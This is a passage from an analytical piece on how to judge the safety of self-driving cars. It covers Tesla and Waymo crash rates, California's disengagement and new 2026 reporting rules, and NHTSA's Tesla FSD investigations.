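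Waymo had no fatal crashes in the roughly 50 million driverless miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers covering the same distance in those places would have been involved in only about one. So an assessor of a small fleet can't learn anything useful from the absence of deaths, and should look at injuries, airbag deployments and police-reportable crashes instead.

All of this assumes that the true crash rate stays constant, which it doesn't when the developer keeps changing the software. A total that spans five versions gives an average rate, which may differ from the rate of the version now in use. Tesla itself splits its chart of FSD miles into those driven on version 12 and later and those on version 11 and earlier. Resetting the count to zero after every update seems too strict, because most updates leave most of the system's behavior unchanged. It would also mean that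 no developer could ever show anything about deaths. But an update can introduce a new fault, so miles driven on old versions don't guarantee a minimum level of safety for the new one.

A reasonable compromise is to calculate the crash rate for each period separately and rely mostly on the newest. This problem is smaller for a fast-growing fleet, because most of its miles are recent. If its total mileage grows by 10% a week, it has driven half of its miles in the last seven or eight weeks.

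### Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles

The Fortune comparison from early 2026 is a good test of these methods. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, attributes the figure of one crash every 57,000 miles to Electrek and describes the 800,000 miles as cumulative paid miles. The Poisson interval is one crash every 34,000 to 105,000 miles.

At Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, a fleet would average 3.5 crashes in about 800,000 miles. It would have 14 or more, as Tesla's robotaxis did, about twice in 100,000 tries, so chance doesn't explain the gap. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) also used a second benchmark of one crash every 500,000 miles, which made Tesla's cars look more than eight times worse than people.

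The mileage figure could be too high or too low. If Tesla's cars in Austin kept to the pace of their first four months, they had covered only about 425,000 miles by mid-January, and the rest of the 800,000 came from the Bay Area. All 14 crashes happened in Austin, so the rate would be one crash every 30,000 miles. If all 800,000 paid miles were in Austin and driving without passengers doubled the total, the rate would be one every 114,000 miles, which closes about half of the gap. Closing all of it would take 3.2 million miles in Austin, which is very hard to believe.

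A more common excuse is that other people caused the crashes, which anyone can check now that Tesla has released its crash narratives. According to Electrek's summaries, another road user ran into the Tesla in six of the 14 crashes, which leaves eight. But the benchmark includes crashes that other people caused, and a fair comparison has to remove those too. If exactly one driver is to blame for every collision between vehicles, the human crash counts in Teoh and colleagues' study imply that drivers are to blame for about 54% of the crashes they are involved in. The expected number of crashes under Tesla's benchmark then falls from 3.5 to 1.9, and eight is still about four times that.

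The reporting threshold makes a much bigger difference. The 14 crashes include one in which a pedicab clipped a stationary Tesla's mirror and another in which a Tesla touched the corner of a curb at 2 mph while reversing into a parking space. Almost nobody would report either to the police. Applying the 22% and 36% shares from Teoh and colleagues and from Jang leaves three to five crashes.

| Assumption | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | Crashes expected from Tesla's benchmark |
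|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press estimate | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 3.5 |
| Austin miles only | 14 | 425,000 | 30,000 | 1.9 |
| Empty driving doubles the miles | 14 | 1.6 million | 114,000 | 7.0 |
| Only crashes the driver caused | 8 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 1.9 |
| Only crashes worth reporting to police | 3 to 5 | 800,000 | 160,000 to 267,000 | 3.5 |

The last row is the fairest comparison. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had one police-reported crash every 246,000 miles on roads other than freeways, close to Tesla's 229,000. In Austin alone, human drivers had one every 287,000 miles. At that rate, they would have 2.8 crashes in 800,000 miles. Three to five crashes is not clearly different from that.

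The 22% and 36% come from years when companies had to report every contact, while Tesla filed under the narrower 2025 rules. In theory, those rules should have excluded some trivial crashes and so raised the police-reportable share. They do not seem to have done so, since Jang's totals imply a share of only about 20% since the start of 2025.

The claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as people was probably wrong, or at least unproven, but the same numbers don't show that the software was safe. If the paid miles include the Bay Area, the crash rate in Austin was nearly twice the figure in the last row. Every car also had a safety monitor to prevent crashes, so the figures measure the software and the monitor together.

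### The driverless fleet since then

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. By late November, Motorhead had counted 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal file, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. Driverless mileage had reached nearly 3.2 million kilometers (about 2 million miles) by the end of September, according to 苏's Tencent News article *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026). Dividing that mileage by the 24 driverless crashes gives one crash every 83,000 miles, with an interval from 56,000 to 130,000.

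Tesla's driverless crash rate seems to have fallen even as the monthly count rose, because mileage grew faster. Motorhead emphasizes that crashes "surged", from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Tesla had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by its July earnings call and perhaps half a million by the end of that month. The nine crashes from May to July, over that distance, give a rate of about 18 per million miles. The 15 crashes in August and September came over roughly 1.5 million miles, or 10 per million. With so few crashes, the fall could be chance, and late reports could still add to the September total.

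The same adjustment for reporting reduces the 24 driverless crashes to between five and nine. Human drivers in Austin would have about seven over the same distance. The comparison is rough because Tesla now also operates in other Texas cities and in Florida, where the human rate may differ. It suggests that the driverless cars crash about as often as human drivers, though their true rate could be much higher or lower.

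Injury counts need the same care. In September, a Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later claimed to have sought medical care. The federal file lists this as a crash with a minor injury and hospitalization, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reported that four of the crashes happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 mph, and that both crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver. Tesla's driverless mileage would leave out those tests, so dividing all eight crashes by that mileage would make the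 service look more dangerous than it is.

### Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving

Robotaxis are a small part of Tesla's exposure. Far more people use FSD in their own cars, and for those cars Tesla publishes rates but not the counts behind them. In their June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal made several criticisms besides the mismatch between airbag and towing crashes.

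They objected that Tesla compares its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older and has fewer modern safety features. Some of the advantage that Tesla credits to FSD may therefore come from automatic braking or from the cars being newer. In Tesla's European dossier, FSD's advantage over manually driven Teslas with active safety features was smaller than the 85% on Musk's chart, which supports this criticism.

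The senators also pointed out that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while the Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into a dangerous situation and the driver takes over eight seconds before the crash, Tesla counts it as manual driving. The effect may be small, because five seconds is long enough to catch most last-moment takeovers, but only Tesla has the data to measure it. Publishing the crash counts under both windows would show the difference.

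The remaining criticism is that the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing from Tesla's data. Tesla relies on its cars to transmit a record of each crash, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. All of these choices would make FSD look safer than it is, which is a reason for suspicion even if each one is defensible on its own.

The senators asked NHTSA to say by 6 July 2026 whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data. They also asked the agency to make companies report mileage, fleet size, and the data behind any public safety claim. In May 2026, NHTSA had already refused to collect mileage.

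The federal Level 2 file offers a partial check on Tesla's trend. Motorhead counts 950 Tesla crashes with driver assistance engaged and an airbag deployed between January and September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. FSD subscriptions grew by 67% over the year to September, as 苏 reported. This gap is weak evidence that Tesla's crash rate rose, because each subscriber may be driving many more miles on FSD than before. In 2025 Tesla was also filing many reports late, so the earlier count may be incomplete.

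Motorhead attributes part of the rise to city driving, which grew from 36% to 42% of FSD miles. But even if a city mile were three times as dangerous as a highway mile, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 7%. Most of the rise must come from more miles, more crashes per mile, or better reporting, and without Tesla's mileage nobody outside the company can tell which.

### What changes when the mileage is known

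Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city and year, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate an actual crash rate. They matched those miles with police-reported crashes and government traffic estimates for the same urban areas and years, and excluded freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval, 60% to 75%). At Waymo's rate, Tesla's 2 million driverless miles would have produced two or three such crashes, compared with the estimated five to nine.

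Even when the mileage is known, a crash rate based on few crashes is unreliable. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes and could easily be several times too high or too low. For crashes with cyclists, the estimate was 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to well over three times that rate.

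The study also relies on a subjective judgment of what a reasonable person would report. As a sensible check, it compared its coding with the federal file, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded as reportable and only 16% of those coded as not reportable. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, so the cars may have been driving on easier streets. The mileage still comes from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that no other company provides its driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash.

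Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, but an empty car has no occupants who could be injured. Jang found that people were injured in 28% of the more serious crashes for automated vehicles and 66% for human drivers. The share for automated vehicles rose to 44% when Jang counted only those with someone inside, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. Preventing injuries this way benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of how well the software drives.

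Waymo's own website reports almost the same reduction, 82%, but from higher rates: 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, against 0.28 and 1.49 in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes, while the IIHS study removes minor crashes from Waymo's count. Either method works if the analyst uses it for both rates. Someone who took Waymo's rate from one source and the human rate from the other could get a reduction of 55% or 93%.

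### Comparing crashes without any mileage

When no mileage estimate is credible, an assessor can still examine the types of crashes a company has. Jang compared the mix of crash types among automated vehicles with that in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56.

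A small share of single-vehicle crashes doesn't prove a low rate of them, because a fleet that other drivers constantly ran into would also have a small share. Waymo's known mileage supports the result, since Teoh and colleagues found that its single-vehicle crashes fell by 85% per mile, more than its crashes overall. The finding on turns is less secure. The language model that sorted the narratives matched the crash type implied by the form's other fields only 74% of the time, and those fields cannot directly identify turns across another vehicle's path.

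Quasi-induced exposure uses crashes to estimate how much a fleet drives. In a rear-end crash, the driver in front usually did little to cause it, so the vehicles that are struck are roughly a random sample of the vehicles on the road. The number of times a fleet is struck can therefore stand in for its mileage. Dividing the number of times it strikes another vehicle by the number of times it is struck measures how often it causes such crashes. For human drivers as a whole the ratio is 1, because every crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

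For driverless vehicles, Jang got a ratio of 0.121, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23, so they ran into someone about once for every eight times someone ran into them. Automated cars might brake abruptly and get hit more often as a result, which would raise the denominator and make the fleet look safer than it is. Waymo's mileage is known, so this can be tested. Other drivers hit its cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, although the interval just includes no difference. If that difference is real, the method understates Waymo's advantage.

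The result mostly reflects Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison. Without Waymo the ratio is 0.143, but the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.45. Even this ratio is little evidence about the companies now on the road, since nearly all of the remaining crashes seem to be Cruise's, and Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023. It can't show that a developer that publishes nothing is safe.

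An assessor can still run the calculation for one company, preferably using the fields that record where each vehicle was damaged. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, but Jang's language model identified only seven of these from the narratives. Companies write the narratives, and the model's classifications tended to follow the companies' framing.

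In Tesla's 17 released robotaxi reports, cars or trucks ran into the back of a Tesla four times, and no Tesla ran into the back of another vehicle in traffic. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a fleet equally likely to strike and be struck would produce the same result one time in 16.

Tesla's mix of crashes is more informative. Seven of the 17 (41%) involved no other vehicle, compared with 8% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. Remote operators caused two of the seven, and the 2025 reporting rules inflate the share by exempting most minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the company's. Even so, cars driven by the software hit a chain, a pole and a curb at low speed, so an outside tester could check how the cars handle these obstacles.

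## California's disengagement reports and what replaced them

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control during testing, because of a failure or for safety. From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report their disengagements and mileage every year. The reports covered even companies that volunteered no safety information, but they were not a safety ranking. In April 2026, California replaced the reports with several new measures.

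### Who had to report, and what

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required a company to report a disengagement when its technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For each one, the company gave the type of road, a plain-language account of the cause, and whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended automated driving. It also listed the miles each test car drove in automated mode each month.

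Only companies with testing permits had to file disengagement reports. That duty ended when a company moved from testing, first with a safety driver and then without one, to commercial deployment. The reports also left out private roads, simulation, testing in other states and any system below Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Tesla classes FSD as Level 2, so its supervised rides in the Bay Area didn't count.

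In the last full year, from December 2024 to November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles, of which 4.19 million were driverless, according to the California State Assembly. Driverless miles grew more than sevenfold from the year before, when companies drove about 4.5 million test miles, 553,000 of them driverless, according to Escalon Times' *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders*.

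Even so, most automated driving in California happened outside these reports. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It carried passengers for 32.3 million of those miles. Its total mileage was therefore 1.9 times its passenger mileage, in line with the earlier estimate based on crashes of empty cars.

### Why miles per disengagement misleads

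The DMV warned, with good reason, that the disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", even though a company's miles per disengagement looks like a safety score.

Companies had to judge for themselves which disengagements to report. Even the DMV has described the old rule in two ways. The regulation covered failures and takeovers needed for safety. But in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, the DMV wrote that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that read the rule broadly would have reported far more disengagements than one that read it narrowly, even if their cars drove identically.

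Companies also chose their own roads and told their test drivers when to take over, so a firm with worse software could report fewer disengagements. Suppose Firm B's software makes twice as many dangerous errors as Firm A's on any given road. Firm A tests downtown and tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, while Firm B tests in quiet suburbs and tells its drivers to wait as long as they can. Firm B then replays each takeover in simulation and reports only those where the car would otherwise have crashed.

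| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100,000 miles downtown | 100 | 200 |
| Errors per 100,000 miles in the suburbs | 20 | 40 |
| Where it drives its 100,000 test miles | Downtown | Suburbs |
| Errors during testing | 100 | 40 |
| Takeovers by test drivers | 200 | 30 |
| Disengagements it reports | 200 | 10 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 500 | 10,000 |

Firm B looks 20 times better, although its software is half as good. The easier roads alone reverse the ranking, since Firm B has 2,500 miles per error and Firm A has 1,000. The instructions to drivers and the simulations then widen the gap. Firm B's drivers also failed to step in for 10 of the 40 errors, which improved its score but put other road users at more risk.

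The score also gives every disengagement the same weight. In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a robotaxi company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that the software shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash, apparently because a diagnostic check wrongly flagged a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The score would count this shutdown the same as a driver taking over early because of a delivery van.

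### What the old reports can still show

The mileage is the most useful part of the old reports because it shows whether a company with a permit was testing, with how many cars and in which months. If a company announced an imminent driverless launch but had logged no driverless test miles in California, an assessor would have good reason to ask where it had tested. It may have tested in another state, so the missing miles do not prove that it did no driverless testing.

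The mileage can also be used as the denominator for a crash rate, provided the crashes involve the same test cars in California. Thirty-six companies held permits to test with a driver in June 2026, down from a peak of 58, and six had received permits to test without one. For many of the smaller companies, this mileage may be the best public figure.

The field showing who ended automated driving deserves more attention than the total number of disengagements. When the software hands over control, it has at least detected a problem, but when the test driver steps in, the software may have missed it, which is more worrying in a car that will soon have no driver. If the share of driver-initiated takeovers rises, the list of causes is worth reading closely, though the rise could also mean that the company has told its drivers to be more careful. The company writes the causes itself, so repeated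 mentions of one problem, such as construction zones, are more useful for deciding what to test than for measuring how often the problem occurs.

### When compliance data stand in for an evaluation

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the misuse of disengagement reports is an example of a wider mistake, in which people compare systems using data that a regulator collected to monitor companies. Even accurate records can fail to support that comparison.

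They describe several ways this can go wrong, most of which appear in the example of Firms A and B. Takeovers do not directly measure danger on the road. The firms drove in different conditions, so their cars did not face the same chances to fail per mile. Each firm also decided which events to record and had an interest in the result.

Their remedy is an "evaluation contract", which starts with a claim and works back to the evidence needed to support it. For the claim that Firm A's cars are safer than Firm B's in San Francisco, the contract would specify what "safer" means, the miles and streets over which to measure it, how each firm records events, and who besides the firms can check the data. Disengagement reports can't meet those terms, though they can support a more modest claim, such as that Firm B tested without a driver in March 2025.

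The paper is a position piece with no new data, and its basic point about disengagements isn't new. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies that found companies reporting unevenly. They don't say how large a mismatch has to be before the data become useless. The missing threshold matters for a developer that publishes nothing, because the company usually has the best data and an outsider will never be able to fill in the whole contract. An assessor can still use the contract as a list of assumptions to state openly, but anyone who requires it to be complete will never be able to say anything about such a company.

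### What companies report now

California's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers, sets out which reports each permit requires.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, mainly for Level 3 |
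| Immobilized vehicles | None | Monthly | Quarterly, mainly for Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Crashes | On the federal schedule | On the federal schedule | On the federal schedule |

Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when an automated car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

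The testing rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* fill two gaps in the federal data. Companies must send the DMV the full content of their federal crash reports for California, including narratives that NHTSA is not allowed to share with the state. They must also tell the DMV when they have nothing to report, so the DMV can distinguish a company with no crashes from one that failed to file. NHTSA dropped this requirement from its own rules in 2025.

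The crash rule still has a weakness, because it requires companies to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision but sets no minimum for the time afterwards. The part of the October 2023 crash that Cruise left out of its federal report came after the first impact.

Mileage is the hardest of the new measures to fake, because the DMV could compare it with odometers or charging records. A company can still raise its total by driving easy miles. The testing reports break down miles by permit type but not by road or city, so a crash rate based on them would have much the same problem as miles per disengagement.

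**System failures** are the closest replacement for disengagements. A company must report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevented the system from driving reliably. It must do so even if a simulation predicted that nothing bad would have happened, which rules out Firm B's method. The DMV adopted this measure after manufacturers argued that many disengagements were routine and had little to do with safety.

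The new definition may exclude some of the most revealing takeovers unless the DMV insists on reading it broadly. Suppose a car whose sensors and computers are all working starts to turn in front of a cyclist, and the test driver brakes. The old rule clearly covered this takeover because safety required it. Under the new one, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and that the software merely made a poor decision. The DMV could reply that the definition includes "degraded" performance and that the form's list of causes includes the actions of other road users.

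**Immobilizations** are stops in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. The DMV used to learn of these only from the news and social media. Companies must now report how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks.

A company could keep its count of immobilizations low by having remote staff advise a stuck car until it moves by itself, however long that takes. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called Waymo spent 53 minutes on hold. Many of those stops blocked traffic but might not count as immobilizations, because the cars eventually finished their trips.

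**Hard braking** counts if the system slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), at a deceleration of more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. A deceleration of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration due to gravity, enough to surprise the driver behind. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

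California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* has fields for the distance to the object and the closing rate (how fast the gap is shrinking), which help show whether a hard stop was good or bad driving. If the object keeps a steady speed, the deceleration needed to avoid it is the closing rate squared, divided by twice the distance. A car closing at 10 m/s on an object 8 meters away needs to brake at 6.25 m/s², so it had to brake hard, perhaps because it detected the object late. At 50 meters, 1 m/s² would have been enough, so the hard braking was probably unnecessary.

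The form also has a category for "no recognized object", which should catch some cases of braking for nothing. It can't catch them all, because companies report what the software perceived, so if the software mistakes a shadow for a car, the company will report a car.

A company can reduce its count of hard-braking events by testing on slower roads or by making the car brake more gently. Gentler braking is an improvement if the car also starts braking earlier, but otherwise it is dangerous. The DMV limited the reports to faster roads after manufacturers commented on its draft, partly because it feared that the public would misread harmless braking. The reports will therefore omit a lot of city driving, including driving on the slow streets where many of Waymo's crashes have happened.

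Exempting deployed fleets from braking reports seems harder to justify. Waymo's commercial fleet does not have to file these reports for any road, yet in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

### Cars that people own

The rules are looser for automated cars that manufacturers provide to private owners for non-commercial use. The manufacturer must still report the mileage and each system failure or immobilization, but can leave out the date, time, location and vehicle identification number.

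Leaving out the location protects owners' privacy, since a series of precise coordinates could reveal where someone lives. But without a date or place, nobody can match a failure to a police report or news story, see whether failures cluster at one junction, or tell whether one faulty car accounts for most of them. Publishing the month and city would have made some of these checks possible without revealing where anyone lives.

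The duty to report also begins only when the manufacturer receives notice of the event. The same weakness in the federal order let two fatal Ford crashes go unnoticed for weeks.

### Whether anyone outside can see the data

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The DMV does not appear to have published any of these reports by early December. The public record also seems to have a gap between November 2025, when the last disengagement reports end, and the start of monthly reporting.

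The reporting sections of the testing rules do not require the DMV to publish anything. *CA AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, would have required the DMV to publish companies' incident reports in an open electronic format. The old regulation did not require publication either, but the DMV released disengagement reports every year, so it may publish the new reports too.

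In the meantime, a researcher can request the data under the California Public Records Act. Companies must give the DMV a redacted copy of what they submit and justify each redaction, and the DMV may have to disclose that copy. The memo to manufacturers requires file names to include the permit number, report type and period, so a researcher can ask for specific files. A request for one company's mileage and braking files for September 2026 is harder to refuse as vague than a request for "safety data".

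A separate agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates paid rides in automated cars and publishes some of the operators' quarterly filings. Platform Aeronaut, a private fleet tracker, uses them to count vehicles, but some of the public copies are redacted.

### Texas and Arizona

Texas publishes a list of vehicles with active registrations, which California's Public Utilities Commission does not. The list gives a better fleet count than volunteers' license plate sightings. Neither Texas nor Arizona appears to publish the mileage, system failure or hard braking data that California's old or new rules would require.

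An assessor in Arizona or Texas has to rely on federal crash reports. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes of automated vehicles in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. Without state mileage reports, an assessor can turn the Arizona and Texas totals into rates only with the company's own mileage or an estimate.

A company can therefore avoid most of California's reporting by operating elsewhere. Tesla, for example, runs its driverless cars in Texas and Florida and classes its Bay Area service as Level 2. But the new rules let the DMV challenge that label. They cover vehicles designed "with the goal of" operating at Level 3 or above, and the DMV can use demonstrations, media reports and other regulators' findings to decide whether a car qualifies. If it decided that a car labelled Level 2 did qualify, the developer would need to get a testing permit and start filing reports.

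## What federal defect investigations reveal

NHTSA can investigate a developer anywhere in the country, unlike California's DMV. Its Office of Defects Investigation looks into possible safety defects in vehicles and their software, and it can demand test results and mileage that a company has never published. Most of what the company hands over stays secret, but NHTSA publishes its own letters, which often show what its investigators suspect and what they have learned from the company's answers.

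### The stages of an investigation

Anyone can ask NHTSA to investigate by filing a defect petition. NHTSA can also open an investigation on its own, usually after it notices a pattern in crash reports or owners' complaints. It begins with a preliminary evaluation and, if the concern remains, moves to a more technical engineering analysis. Transport Topics notes that an engineering analysis can give NHTSA the basis for seeking a recall.

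A company can end this process early by voluntarily recalling the product. In 2023 NHTSA began investigating Cruise over inappropriate hard braking that had led to rear-end collisions. It closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall, according to the California State Assembly. A recall of driving software is often a software update, but the company still has to file a public report on the defect and the fix.

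Outside this sequence, NHTSA uses audit queries to check whether a company has met a legal duty, such as reporting crashes on time.

| Type of file | Code | What NHTSA is deciding | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | DP | Whether to investigate | The petition, a short summary and the eventual decision |
| Preliminary evaluation | PE | Whether there may be a safety defect | Opening summary, complaint numbers, NHTSA's requests, closing report |
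| Engineering analysis | EA | What causes the problem and whether it warrants a recall | The same, with more technical requests |
| Recall | None of these | Whether the company's fix is adequate | The company's account of the defect, the number of vehicles and the fix |
| Audit query | AQ | Whether the company met a legal duty | Opening summary, NHTSA's requests, closing report |

Each investigation number starts with a code for the type of investigation, followed by the year and a serial number, so PE25012 is preliminary evaluation number 12 of 2025. Searching NHTSA's website for that number brings up the file. In the Tesla files, the names of opening summaries start with INOA, information requests with INIM, extensions with INRE, company letters with INRL and closing reports with INCLA.

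### How to read an opening summary

PE25012 concerns Teslas that allegedly broke traffic laws while using FSD. NHTSA's opening summary, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (7 October 2025), lists 2.88 million vehicles, 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries, figures that the press repeated widely.

The 2.88 million figure covers every Tesla that has had FSD, however little its driver used it. The 58 reports consist of 44 owner complaints, 11 crash reports that Tesla had to file under the Standing General Order, and three press articles, including a *MotorTrend* long-term review and a *Forbes* writer's account of a test drive. Most of the 58 are therefore allegations of bad driving without a crash. Dividing 58 by 2.88 million would not give a useful failure rate, because few drivers whose car runs a red light will report it to the government.

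The written part of the summary is more informative than the totals. In six of the crash reports, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and hit other vehicles. Four of those crashes injured people. In at least some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely before entering the intersection. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA discussed them with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority and concluded that the problem might be repeatable.

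A repeatable error is easier to study than a random one because an outside tester can return to the same place. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that intersection. But a fix there doesn't show that the software would now handle a similar intersection elsewhere.

According to the summary, NHTSA also plans to examine whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver has no time to intervene. NHTSA is asking because FSD is a Level 2 system, so Tesla can answer any complaint by pointing out that the driver was responsible. If even attentive drivers sometimes have no time to intervene, making them responsible would not make the system safe.

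To check the complaints themselves, a reader can look up the 44 reference numbers in NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025).

### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

By 3 December 2025, the number of reports had risen from 58 to 80. Electrek (2026) called this a 60% jump in documented violations, but the increase was 38%, and many of the reports were still unverified allegations.

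That day NHTSA sent Tesla 11 multi-part requests in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). A letter like this is itself evidence, because investigators tend to ask for data they believe exist and about causes they think plausible. Some of the letter is boilerplate, including a definition of "document" that covers desk calendars and faxes, so the requests specific to the case are more worth reading closely.

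NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD engaged and not engaged, data it doesn't collect under the Standing General Order. If Tesla answered, NHTSA can calculate a rate per mile, but nobody outside the two organizations can check it.

NHTSA asked which map version the car was using in each incident, and how FSD handles conflicts between its map and what its cameras detect. Investigators apparently suspect that map errors contribute to some violations, which would fit the repeated incidents in Joppa.

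For each crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what FSD perceived, what it planned to do and whether it showed that plan to the driver. NHTSA evidently believes that Tesla's cars record at least some of this. It also asked whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash, what related changes Tesla planned for the next 120 days and, if Tesla did not intend to recall the cars, why not.

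These requests are leads and should not be cited as findings. Investigators ask broad questions so that a company can't use a gap in the wording to avoid answering, and Tesla may have replied that some of the data do not exist.

### Four extensions

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, it asked for more time on 10 of the 11 requests. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla said that the period had included the holidays and that it was also answering two other large requests, one of them in the audit of its late crash reports. Its keyword search had also left 8,313 records for staff to review by hand, at about 300 a day.

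The figure of 8,313 is the number of records Tesla had to review by hand, not a count of traffic violations. Tesla said its keyword search had returned many unrelated records, so people had to read them. The delay was plausible, since reading 8,313 records at about 300 a day takes nearly 28 working days.

| Decision by NHTSA | Material | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | Ten of the 11 requests | 23 February |
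| 20 February 2026 | Vehicle logs, crash recorder data and video | 9 March |
| 4 March 2026 | Tesla's tests and design changes | 13 April |
| 20 March 2026 | Accounts of individual crashes | 17 April |

NHTSA granted the February request a day after Tesla made it. In March, the agency gave Tesla more time to produce material on tests and design changes, which it had agreed Tesla would produce only for FSD (Supervised). The investigation also covers the earlier FSD (Beta), so NHTSA may never see Tesla's tests of the software involved in some of the older incidents.

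The last memo, from NHTSA, allowed Tesla to replace some written crash accounts with data the two sides had agreed on. With that extension, the final deadline fell more than six months after the investigation opened. The case was then still a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA had not decided whether FSD was defective. A later upgrade or closing report would change the case's status, so it is worth searching for PE25012 before citing it.

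### What confidentiality removes

The only public part of a company's reply may be a lawyer's letter asking NHTSA to keep the rest confidential. Tesla sent such a letter in December 2024 with its first answers on FSD crashes in poor visibility, requesting confidentiality "in perpetuity" for everything it had marked confidential. Besides its usual trade-secret argument, Tesla warned that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand.

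Harm to Tesla's brand is a weak reason for secrecy, since almost any evidence of a serious defect would cause it. Tesla repeated both arguments in nearly the same words in November 2025, this time about its late crash reports. The wording is evidently a template, so an assessor can't infer much from it about a particular set of documents.

Sometimes a company's entire response is withheld from the public. In August 2025 Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of one response, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records only that no public version is available.

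Even so, the letters reveal a little. The December 2024 letter mentions an internal analysis of FSD's effectiveness, so at least one exists. The subject line of another letter Tesla sent, in December 2025, shows that NHTSA had requested data on 22 crash reports. Three months later, the agency counted only nine crashes in the visibility investigation. It may have looked at the others and ruled them out, but the public file contains no explanation for the difference.

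### The low-visibility investigation

NHTSA opened the visibility investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 because of four crash reports. It closed PE24031 on 18 March 2026 after upgrading the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, so the closure does not mean that NHTSA cleared Tesla. EA26002 covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to its opening summary (NHTSA, 2026).

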